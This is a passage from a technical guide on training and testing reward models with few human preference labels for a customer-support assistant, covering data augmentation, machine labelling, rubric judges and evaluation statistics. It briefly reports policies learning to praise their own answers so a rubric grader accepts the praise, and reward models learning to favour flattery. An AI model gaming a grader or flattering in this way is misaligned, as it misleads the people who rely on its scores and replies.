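| RM-Bench, overall | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 77.6% | 69.9% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| JudgeBench | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| Training, in node-hours | 8 | 1,475 |

The generative model did better overall because of mathematics and code, but it was nearly 8 points worse on chat. Much of its advantage seems to come from the reasoning backbone. On the larger HelpSteer3 data, a generative model built on Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.5% on RM-Bench, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same backbone scored 78.5%. Each generative score also takes over a hundred times as much computation, which is a serious drawback when a policy produces thousands of replies. For a support line, a Bradley–Terry model is the better first choice.

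### The backbone and how much of it to train

A newer backbone can help more than a larger one. Trained on HelpSteer2's five ratings, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 92.4% on RewardBench. With the same ratings, Llama 3 70B, released a few months earlier, scored 88.8%, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 scored 92.0%. Training settings differed somewhat between the two papers, but the 3.6-point gain over Llama 3 required no new labels. The team should try two or three current backbones on its first round of comparisons before choosing one.

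The team also has to decide how many weights to change. Full training updates all of them. Glaese and colleagues froze the bottom 64 layers of Sparrow's backbone and trained the top 16, mainly to save memory. A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

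The cheapest option is to freeze the backbone and train only the linear head. If $h$ is the backbone's internal state after reading a reply and $w$ is the head's weights, then

$$\Delta = w \cdot (h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{bad}}),$$

so training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of numbers. The backbone reads each reply once, and every later fit takes seconds.

Even this small model can overfit. With 4,096 weights and fewer than 4,096 comparisons, some setting of the weights will normally fit every training label, even if the labels are random. The team therefore needs to penalize large weights. A frozen backbone also limits what the head can learn. If the final state doesn't represent whether a reply repeats a step from three turns ago, no setting of the head's weights can recover that information, but an adapter can change what the backbone computes.

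Neither NVIDIA nor DeepMind compared full training, adapters and a linear head on the same small dataset. A sensible approach is to fit the linear head first and use a more flexible method only if it does better on held-out comparisons.

### Passes, learning rates and random seeds

Bradley–Terry models overfit on a second pass over HelpSteer2-Preference, with a much higher held-out loss and a lower RewardBench score. The regression models trained for two passes. One likely reason for the difference is that a rating gives the score a fixed target, while the model can always lower the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the gap on a comparison it already ranks correctly. In OpenAI's experiments, extra passes also did little to make up for having fewer comparisons.

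For the 70-billion-parameter backbones, NVIDIA tried learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 3e-6. Its best run on fewer than 5,000 science comparisons used 2e-6, and the best checkpoint came after 60 updates. Adapters usually need a learning rate at least ten times higher. These runs take much less time than labelling. The science run took 4 node-hours (32 processor-hours), while the support team's judgments take 500 hours of people's time.

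The team can therefore repeat each run with different random seeds, which change the head's starting weights and the order of the comparisons. Suppose three seeds give accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72%. Their average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a single run at 71% with a new loss is no evidence that the loss is better. Averaging the three models' scores for each reply also cancels some of the errors specific to one run.

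### A starting recipe for the support team

The team's labelling plan produces 3,333 training comparisons. A reasonable first attempt is as follows:

1. Ask for a choice with strength, an overall rating from 0 to 4 for each reply, and a yes or no on two or three rules, such as whether the reply repeats a failed step. Randomize which draft appears first, because NVIDIA's annotators chose the second reply slightly more often (41.6% of the time, against 36.5% for the first).
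2. Hold out a tenth of each round for choosing settings, keeping turns from the same conversation together. Leave the 500 test comparisons alone.
3. Fit a linear head on a frozen backbone of about 8 billion parameters, trying several penalties on large weights.
4. Train a rank-16 adapter and head with the scaled loss for one pass. In batches of 32, the remaining 3,000 comparisons give 94 updates. Try three learning rates with three seeds each, and measure the held-out loss every 10 updates.
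5. Repeat the best setting from a model first trained on the overall ratings. Keep this extra stage only if it helps across all three seeds.
6. Retrain on all 3,333 comparisons, stopping after the same share of a pass as the best run, and use the test set once.

Held-out loss is a better guide than accuracy for deciding when to stop training. With about 333 held-out comparisons, accuracy has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy can also stay flat while the model becomes overconfident. The team should compute the held-out loss without the strength weights.

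The clearest sign of overfitting is a held-out loss that rises while the training loss falls. During the first pass through the data, the loss on each new batch also works as a held-out measure, because the model hasn't yet trained on those comparisons. A sudden drop in this loss at the start of the second pass therefore suggests that the model has memorized individual comparisons.

Annotators' own disagreement sets a rough lower limit on an honest loss. If each judgment is right 84% of the time, as 73% agreement implies, even a perfect model has an average loss of

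$$-0.84\log 0.84 - 0.16\log 0.16 \approx 0.44.$$

If annotators instead agree completely on 46% of comparisons and guess on the rest, the limit is about 0.37. A training loss of 0.2 on single judgments would mean the model had learned many of the annotators' mistakes along with their preferences. The team should then go back to an earlier saved version, lower the learning rate or train fewer weights.

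## Adding other data to a small human set

The support team's plan yields only 3,333 training comparisons, and the team has no money for more judgments. Other data costs much less. The team can use votes from public forums, verdicts from a language model, variations on its existing pairs, or the messages customers send after a reply. A reward model can learn from all of these, but they also add opinions that nobody on the team has checked.

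### Starting from public votes

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tried training reward models on millions of pairs of texts from public websites before training them on a small dataset. They called the first stage preference model pretraining. They used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit, with upvotes deciding which text in each pair was better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, each showing a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

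They then trained the models on small samples from other tasks, including comparing summaries, picking plausible endings to short passages and making ethical judgements. With 500 pairs from the new task, pretraining clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped large models less. None of the tasks involved choosing between an assistant's replies in a dialogue, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for a support line.

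Pretraining worked better when the model learned to label each text as good or bad than when it learned to rank one text above another. The advantage was about 5 points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. Askell and colleagues think this is because a model that has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it when the new task ranks things differently. They tested this with made-up symbols, pretraining models on scrambled versions of the correct order. The more scrambled the order, the more data the models later needed, and in the worst cases they did worse than models with no pretraining.

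Few teams would now collect forum votes themselves, because they can download an open reward model trained on a large general dataset and continue training it on their own comparisons. This is common practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

The symbol experiment suggests that starting from an open reward model could cause problems, because the model already has a firm ranking. If it puts long, thorough answers first, 3,000 comparisons may not be enough to change that. The support team can test this with little compute by running its training recipe twice, once from an ordinary backbone and once from an open reward model.

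### Machine labels that people correct

A language model can label 100,000 pairs for much less than people would charge. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the labels most worth correcting:

1. A language model labels every pair, following a short description of the task.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by how strongly its scores support the label.
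3. Where the scores strongly contradict the label, the method reverses it automatically. People judge pairs starting from the edge of that group.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that the scores support. The most doubtful machine labels stay out.
5. After several rounds, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. On Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels to 89.6%, with humans labeling 6% of the full dataset. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with humans labeling 7%. Those shares are small only because the datasets are large; they come to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 judgments, or about a quarter of the pairs in the subset used for the rounds.

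Accuracy near 90% is suspiciously high for preferences on which people often disagree. No annotators took part in the study. The "human" labels came from the published datasets, and the researchers first reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels that a reward model disagreed with. This should make the labels unusually easy for another reward model to predict. The reversals may well have corrected many mistakes, since policies trained on the altered labels did better, but a team using real annotators should expect lower accuracy.

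Comparing versions of the method is more informative. Starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without human labels, accuracy reached 75.7%. With human labels but no repetition, and with the doubtful machine labels left in, it reached only 75.8%. Around 8,000 corrected labels in a pool of 40,000 made almost no difference until the researchers gave them more weight and removed doubtful machine labels. Active learning with human labels alone avoids this problem but gives up the extra data.

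### A human-checked core for millions of machine labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million public pairs, nearly all containing machine-written text, and worked in two stages, with people guiding the labelling from the start.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered up to a million pairs. Annotators checked a "gold" set, and language models labelled a "silver" set using prompts that included similar gold comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong and sent them for labelling.

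In the second stage, which involved no new human annotation, the researchers trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a public pair if its label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

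To measure the human contribution, the researchers repeated the first stage without it. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

| How the researchers treated the public pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Used them unchanged | 72.2 |
| Filtered them with language models and a reward model | 74.2 |
| Filtered them with human guidance as well | 79.0 |
| Also reversed the labels of rejected pairs and put them back | 83.0 |

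Putting reversed pairs back without human guidance raised the score only to 74.5. Identifying the wrong labels seems to be the hard part, and the language models could not do it well alone.

Human annotators also needed help. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the starting model by 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had machine-written notes on what a good reply should contain, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which added search engines and chatbots. The annotators made the final decision, but the experiment can't separate their judgment from the chatbots' judgment or biases.

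The project had fewer than 20 annotators and lasted about nine months. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but its rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week implies about 100,000. Even the lower figure is about 17 times the support team's whole budget. The team would do better to download the finished reward model than to repeat the project. It could still use the project's method of showing a labelling model similar human-labelled comparisons before it labels each new pair, which gained 0.9 points over plain machine labelling.

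### Making new pairs from old ones

A team can also create more comparisons from the ones it has, as Tao and colleagues do without writing any new text. A small network called a variational autoencoder compresses the backbone's internal state for each labelled reply to 16 numbers, then expands it again. Adding a little random noise before the expansion produces a slightly different reply in numerical form. Each noisy copy keeps the original reply's label, preferred or rejected.

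Expanding a set of 1,000 of Anthropic's comparisons eightfold raised the average gold score of best-of-16 replies from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating new replies as text and labelling them with a reward model raised the score to 1.93 and took 5.2 hours instead of 0.4. The first method also helped with only 100 comparisons, where a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Gold scores don't establish that people would notice the improvement.

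The noise has to be small. In the fourfold version, a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96 and a variance of 1 gave 1.51. Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair keeps its original order if the true gap in quality is larger than the errors from the noise and the compression. The order is therefore easiest to reverse when two responses are close in quality, and those pairs are often the ones that needed an expert to label. A wrong label also carries over to the synthetic pairs made from it. And if no response in the dataset offers to send an engineer, adding noise is unlikely to create one that does.

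*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) expands a small dataset by generating more verdicts on the labelled comparisons rather than more replies. A generative reward model writes many reasoned verdicts on each comparison. Verdicts that match the human label count as good, and the others as bad. Each good verdict is paired with each bad one, so two good verdicts and three bad ones make six pairs, and the model learns from these pairs to prefer the good reasoning. Pairs count for more when the model wrote both verdicts confidently, so a confident mistake has more influence than a hesitant one.

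With 3,000 comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone, this method reached 80.4% on RewardBench and 83.0% on a set of medical questions. Without the training, the same backbone scored 65.0% and 51.0%. Zhao and colleagues also report a large advantage over a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same amount of data, but that model did worse than guessing on two other tests (46.7% and 44.2%). Something probably went wrong in its training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better. GPT-4o, with no training on the data, scored 80.1% on RewardBench and 81.0% on the medical questions, so it makes sense to try prompting a strong model before building anything this elaborate.

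The method also depends heavily on correct labels. If an agent picked the wrong diagnosis, the model learns to write persuasive arguments for it.

### Learning from what customers write next

Users' follow-up messages can provide labels without annotators. For example, a customer who answers "I already tried that" is indicating that the previous reply didn't help. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. A language model sorted the messages by how satisfied the user seemed, and dropping the unclear ones left 186,000 labelled replies.

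Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the 95.1% of the best 70-billion-parameter model they compared it with. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7% and the larger model scored 54.0%. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users also gave better results.

But users' complaints can be unfair. Users objected when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. With the correction, the smaller of their two models preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. However, the model's accuracy in preferring the helpful answer to harmless requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

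A support line would have the same problem with customers who are angry about a correctly refused refund. It would also get no feedback from customers who give up without complaining. The method is best for finding faults that many customers mention. Senior agents should check complaints about company policy before they become labels.

### When added data outvotes the annotators

Suppose the support team mixes 3,000 human comparisons with 100,000 machine-labelled ones. Some pairs compare a short, correct diagnosis with a long, wrong one. In these pairs, the machine labeller picks the long reply 70% of the time, and the agents pick it 20%. If such pairs make up the same share of both sets, the long reply wins 69% of them in the mixture, and the reward model learns to favour it. Each human comparison would have to count more than 22 times to bring that figure below half. Weights that large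 risk overfitting. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, repeating human labels eight times worked less well than repeating them four times.

A reward model trained on an AI's judgments may favor flattery even if the AI's instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model judged replies using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages flattery, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's judgments still gave flattery a positive weight. The researchers could see that weight because their reward model scored replies on named qualities, and they could prohibit a positive value. An ordinary reward model has no single weight for flattery to inspect.

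Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, note that mixing a few human labels into many machine labels generally doesn't correct the bias and may reinforce it. They estimate the bias and subtract it. The machine labels the human-judged pairs too, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = L_{\text{machine}}^{\text{pool}} - \left(L_{\text{machine}}^{\text{human pairs}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{human pairs}}\right).$$

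The first term is the average loss on the machine-labelled pool. The bracket measures how much the loss changes when machine labels replace human ones on the same pairs. If the replies in the two sets come from different models, the human pairs also need weights to make them resemble the pool. Xia and colleagues developed this method for DPO, but the same subtraction works with a reward model's loss. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators.

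The quality of the correction depends on the human set. Where the person and the machine agree, the two terms in the bracket cancel. If they agree on 80% of 3,000 comparisons, the whole correction comes from the other 600. For each of these, the bracket adds the score gap in favour of the human choice, so the team would have to stop training early, as with the corrected loss for wrong labels.

### Catching imported biases

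A held-out set of human-labeled dialogues can reveal the problem before it reaches customers. The agents must label this set without seeing the machine's labels, and the team must remove near-copies of the held-out dialogues from the added data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* dropped any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt.

The team should first run the labelling model on the held-out comparisons and check whether its errors favour one kind of reply. Suppose the agents chose the longer reply in 150 comparisons and the shorter reply in another 150, and the model reverses 15 of the first group and 50 of the second. It makes over three times as many mistakes when the agents preferred the shorter reply, a difference far too large to be chance. Overall agreement would not reveal this bias, because 78% is above the roughly 73% rate at which two people agree. The team can repeat the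 check for apologies, numbered steps and each common topic.

The team should then train one reward model with the added data and one without, and compare them on the same held-out comparisons. If the added data corrects the model's errors on 30 of 333 comparisons and introduces errors on 12 others, accuracy rises by 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 2. A senior agent should still read the 12. If the agents preferred a curt but correct diagnosis in nine of them, the added data has trained the model to score courtesy above accuracy. The team can then drop the machine labels for that kind of pair and use only the human comparisons in the final stage of training.

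## Turning a few labelled pairs into written criteria

The support team could store annotators' preferences in a page of text instead of in a network's weights, where the reward models described so far keep them. A language model reads a few dozen labelled comparisons and writes a rubric, a list of criteria that would explain the annotators' choices. Another language model, the judge, then applies the rubric to new replies. This can work without training either model, and the agents can read the rubric.

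*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an early version of this approach, uses a language model to propose principles that might explain a dataset's choices, then merges near-duplicates and drops principles that predict the choices badly. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for very small datasets, with a method called Auto-Rubric.

### How Auto-Rubric works

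The method takes comparisons in batches of ten, with Qwen3-32B doing the writing:

1. The model sees one comparison with its label and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. It judges the same two replies by those criteria alone. If it picks the wrong one, it gets feedback on the error and revises the criteria, up to ten times.
3. After each batch, a selection step pools the new criteria with those kept earlier and picks a small, varied set.
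4. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost no variety.
5. The model arranges the remaining criteria under five headings, each with a few concrete checks.

The first drafts of the criteria matched the human label in 86% of comparisons, and revision raised this to 96%. This agreement is fairly easy to achieve, because each criterion only has to explain the comparison it came from.

For the selection step, an embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. If the vectors of $n$ criteria form the columns of a matrix $E$, the set's coding rate is

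$$C = \frac12\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^\top E\right),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Suppose every vector has length 1. A single criterion then scores 0.80. Adding an unrelated one raises the score to 1.10, adding a close paraphrase (a cosine similarity of 0.9) raises it to 0.88, and adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, copying one of them lowers the score from 1.10 to 1.07, because $n$ grows and the copy brings nothing new. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises the score most.

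On the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the process stopped after the seventh, with 70 comparisons and about 60 criteria. But the stopping rule measures how varied the criteria are, not how well they predict people's choices. If medical alarms come up in 1% of the support team's dialogues, 70 random comparisons have an even chance of including none, and the process could stop before one appears.

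### What the 70 comparisons added

With this rubric, a Qwen3-8B judge scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same backbone, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as using about 370,000 times less data, but that figure doesn't account for what the judge had already learned. Without a rubric, the judge scored 74.37%, so the rubric from the 70 comparisons added about 6.5 points.

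| 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average, with RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 judge, no rubric | 74.4% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3 judge, hand-written prompt | 78.9% | 85.9% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 judge, *Inverse Constitutional AI* | 79.7% | 88.2% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 judge, Auto-Rubric | 80.9% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 82.0% |
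| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 86.5% | 96.0% | 83.4% | 90.9% |

The hand-written prompt, adapted from the Arena-Hard benchmark, used no labelled comparisons and came within 2 points of the induced rubric on RewardBench 2. With a Qwen3-32B judge, the prompt scored slightly higher there (83.2% against 82.3%), though the induced rubric did better on average. On RM-Bench, the judge outscored the fitted Qwen3 model even without a rubric.

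The result depends heavily on the backbone. As a judge with the induced rubric, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 45.4% on RewardBench 2, up from 43.8% without it. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5%. A rubric can't do much for a judge that isn't already good at comparing answers.

The choice of human labels seems to have mattered little. Five runs on different samples of comparisons gave nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a rubric induced from GPT-4's labels instead of people's scored 80.5%. This stability is reassuring, but it also suggests that the rubric mostly covers what nearly anyone would want from an answer. Its five headings are factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, completeness, and fidelity to tone and context. A support team that wants the judge to learn its own agents' preferences needs more than these general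 criteria.

The labels also took more work than one judgment for each of the 70 pairs. Each comparison rested on at least three judgments, so the rubric used at least 210, and NVIDIA had already removed the comparisons on which people disagreed widely. On RewardBench 2, the judge gave ten verdicts per item and took the majority, though the rubric helped by a similar amount with only one verdict.

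Benchmarks with settled answers probably overstate how well the approach works. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used six language models to induce principles from three preference datasets, including PRISM. Judges applying those principles matched about 65% of the held-out choices. The Bradley–Terry models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did about as well, but the datasets differ too much to say which approach predicts people's choices better.

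Accuracy could be even lower on a support line, where the agents have information the judge lacks. If the company's engineers have learned that evening dropouts on one router model come from a faulty power supply, a judge may still score the usual advice about wireless interference higher. A few labelled comparisons could reveal the rule, but only if they include that router.

### Writing a new rubric for each question

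Auto-Rubric applies the same rubric to every question. A rubric written for each question can be more specific, but there is no human label to check it against when it is used.

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained judges on 5,000 comparisons and then gave them rubrics that the models had written themselves. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu 3 8B and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3-8B.

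These averages combine large gains and large losses. On 300 hard comparisons, the Qwen3 judge was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with rubrics that GPT-5 graded as good, and 49% with rubrics it graded as poor. GPT-5 based its grades partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred reply from the other, so a team that doesn't yet know which reply is preferred couldn't identify the good rubrics as reliably.

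C2 trains the judge to ignore misleading rubrics. For each training comparison, the method samples 16 rubrics and measures how far each one moves the judge towards or away from the recorded label. The most helpful and most misleading rubrics then become training examples for both the judge and the model that writes rubrics. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, but each verdict took about 2.5 times as much computation. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the Qwen3 judge scored 70%, compared with 52% for a judge without this training.

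*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer on a much larger collection. A language model compares better and worse replies, then writes hard rules, such as a length limit stated in the request, and broader principles. OpenRubrics discards rubrics that don't reproduce the recorded preference. A trained rubric writer and a trained judge, both based on Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.1% over ten tests, compared with 57.7% when the same model did both jobs without this training.

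That gain comes from both better rubrics and a better judge. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rubrics alone by leaving a Qwen3-8B judge untrained and training only the rubric writer, on 3,000 of the roughly 35,600 samples in OpenRubrics. The judge averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks without rubrics and 85.8% with the trained writer's rubrics. Training the writer on 1,000 samples gave 85.6%, and on 12,000 gave 86.0%, so learning to write useful rubrics takes few examples.

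However, the small model learned to write rubrics from examples generated by a 235-billion-parameter model. It also processes both replies before it generates the criteria. In one published example, the worse reply breaks off mid-sentence, and the first criterion is that an answer must not do so. Such criteria may explain a verdict well, but the team could not have agreed on them in advance.

The no-rubric baseline also varies widely between papers. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B without a rubric scores 74.7% in *CDRRM*, 80.1% in *C2* and 86.9% in the Auto-Rubric experiments, where the judge reasoned at length before answering. *CDRRM*'s rubrics raised its judge's score to 86.1%. Letting a judge reason for longer may therefore help as much as giving it a rubric, and it needs no labels.

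People still seem to write better rubrics than models do. *RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges did worse with rubrics they generated themselves than with human-written ones, and that extra computation did not close the gap.

### Training an assistant with rubrics

Xie and colleagues used their rubric judge to label pairs of replies and trained Qwen2.5-7B on those labels with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the resulting policy won 54.2% of its comparisons, about the same as a policy trained on Skywork's labels (55.1%). After an adjustment for style, the rubric policy's win rate was 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for the Skywork policy. This suggests that the rubric rewarded length and formatting less than Skywork's labels did, but the Skywork figures came from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

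Kawabata and Sugawara made a cleaner comparison by running the same procedure with and without rubrics for the judge. Rubrics raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu 3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3.

In DPO, the judge labels a fixed set of replies. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the rubric, because the policy keeps producing new replies and can find gaps in it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which assistants learned to praise their own answers as the most relevant, and the grader often accepted this praise. The paper proposes updating the rubric during training. A language model compares replies from the current policy with replies from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria.

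| Qwen2.5-7B policy | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, with criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The adjusted figures barely change, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. That would be a poor result for a support line, where customers want short replies.

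The most direct evidence on training with induced rubrics comes from image generation. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses the same cycle of proposing, checking and revising criteria, then trains an image generator on the judge's verdicts. The generator's score on the GenEval test rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

### Reading and correcting a rubric

Support agents can read a rubric and dispute its criteria, which they can't do with a reward model's 8 billion weights. One check in the Auto-Rubric list is to "cover all major aspects implied by the prompt". On a support line, that could favour a reply listing six possible faults over one asking which lights are on. A senior agent can replace it with "suggest or ask one thing at a time" in a minute. Changing the same preference in a fitted reward model takes new labels and another training run. The agents can also delete the checks about role-play and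 add the rule about the faulty power supply, even if no comparison in the sample revealed it.

The team can find the criteria that need attention by applying each one alone to held-out comparisons and reading the cases it gets wrong. When Xie and colleagues tested their five headings this way, the judge could reach a verdict on most items with any single heading, but was right only 59% to 68% of the time. The full rubric did much better because the judge weighed the headings together.

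Nobody can inspect that weighing. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, once with a judge that read the whole list and once with a majority vote over the separate principles, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. More careful wording raised that agreement to 78%. Different models applying the same principle chose the same reply about 72% of the time, while a single model asked twice chose the same reply 80% of the time. The support team should therefore write down which criterion wins a conflict, such as a correct diagnosis outranking courtesy, and retest the rubric whenever it changes the judge model.

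### Which to use on the support line

The team already has the material for a rubric. If three agents judge the same 100 comparisons in the practice round, the team will have more labelled comparisons than Auto-Rubric needed, without collecting extra judgments. The guidelines the agents wrote for annotators may work just as well as an induced rubric when pasted into the judge's prompt. The team can run a strong judge on the 333 held-out comparisons with no rubric, with the guidelines and with the induced rubric, and see which version agrees best with the agents.

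A rubric is the better choice at the start, when there are too few labels to fit a model, and for preferences that agents can state as rules. It is also easy to update. For example, if the company changes its refund policy, someone can edit the relevant line.

Fitted weights are better when the system must score many replies. A judge that compares two drafts at a time needs 15 contests to choose the best of 16, or 150 written verdicts with ten votes per contest, whereas a fitted model computes 16 quick scores. Fitted weights can also use the other 3,000 or so comparisons, while Auto-Rubric stops once new criteria add no variety. Some of the information in those comparisons may be hard to put into words, such as when a polite customer is about to give up.

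The team can also use both, with the rubric judge labelling extra pairs to train the reward model. These labels need the same checks as any other machine labels. If the two rank a pair differently, a senior agent should read it, because either the rubric lacks a rule or the reward model has learned something the agents never intended.

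## Testing a reward model built on few labels

The support team may by now have a fitted reward model, a second version trained with extra machine labels, and a judge that follows a rubric. To choose among them, the team has 500 test comparisons, each judged by three agents. A test this small can easily overstate the performance of a model trained on similar examples, and chance alone can give a worse candidate the highest score.

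### Keeping the test separate

All comparisons from a conversation should go to the same side of the split between training and test data. Shuffling the comparisons and setting some aside can put one from turn 2 of a conversation in the training set and one from turn 5 in the test set. The model can then do well at turn 5 because it has already learned which advice suited that customer. An outage causes the same leak across conversations, since 40 customers may report the same fault in one evening. Taking the test conversations from later weeks than the training ones prevents most of this.

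Annotators' habits also leak between the training and test sets. If an agent who likes numbered steps labels both sets, a model that has learned to prefer them will score higher, although other agents might not share the preference. In the InstructGPT work, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on annotators whose labels were not in the reward model's training data. Three of the six senior agents could judge only the diagnosis half of the test set, at 250 judgments each, while the other three judge the close training comparisons. If the team can't spare people for this, it can train on nine agents' labels, test on the other three agents' labels from different conversations, and repeat this until every agent has been left out once.

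### What 500 comparisons can tell

For a measured accuracy $a$ on $n$ comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the formula gives a margin of error of about ±4 points with 500 comparisons and ±6 with 200. It assumes the comparisons are independent, so the margin is too narrow when some come from the same conversation. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recording how much the accuracy varies. The support team can do the same with whole conversations.

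Telling two models apart is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{d^2}$$

comparisons, where $V$ is the variance that each comparison contributes to the difference. If one model is right 70% of the time and the other 73%, and each has its own test set, $V$ is 0.21 + 0.20 and $n$ is about 3,550 per model.

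Testing both models on the same comparisons requires far fewer comparisons, because hard items then lower both models' scores. Suppose the models choose different replies on 15% of comparisons, with the better model right on 9% and the worse one on 6%. $V$ falls to about 0.15 and $n$ to about 1,300. With 500 shared comparisons, the team can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points.

The models agree on the other 85% of comparisons, so labelling those wouldn't help the team choose between them. The team can run both models on thousands of unlabelled pairs from its logs and have agents label a random sample of the pairs on which they disagree. About 195 perfect labels would be enough, or 420 single judgments if each is right 84% of the time. Those labels show which model is better but not how accurate either one is.

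A test set also becomes less reliable when the team reuses it to compare models. If the team tries 20 equally good models, any two of which disagree on 15% of the 500 comparisons, the highest-scoring one will look about 2 points better than it is.

### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels put a ceiling on measured accuracy. If a share $q$ of the labels is right and the errors are random, a model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

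$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

Suppose the team has 4,500 comparisons, each judged once, and the reward model agrees with 64% of the judgments. The sampling error is only ±1.4 percentage points. But the model's true accuracy is 64% if every label is right, 71% if 84% of the labels are right, and 78% if 75% of them are right. Collecting more single judgments doesn't narrow the range from 64% to 78%.

Repeated judgments make it possible to estimate $q$ from how often agents agree. With 500 comparisons judged three times each, the corrected accuracy has an interval of about ±5 points, which is wide but roughly centred on the true accuracy. A model that contradicts a unanimous label has probably made a mistake. A few hundred comparisons with several judgments each are therefore better than thousands with one judgment each for measuring how good a model is. Single judgments are still cheaper for choosing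 between two models, as long as the errors are random.

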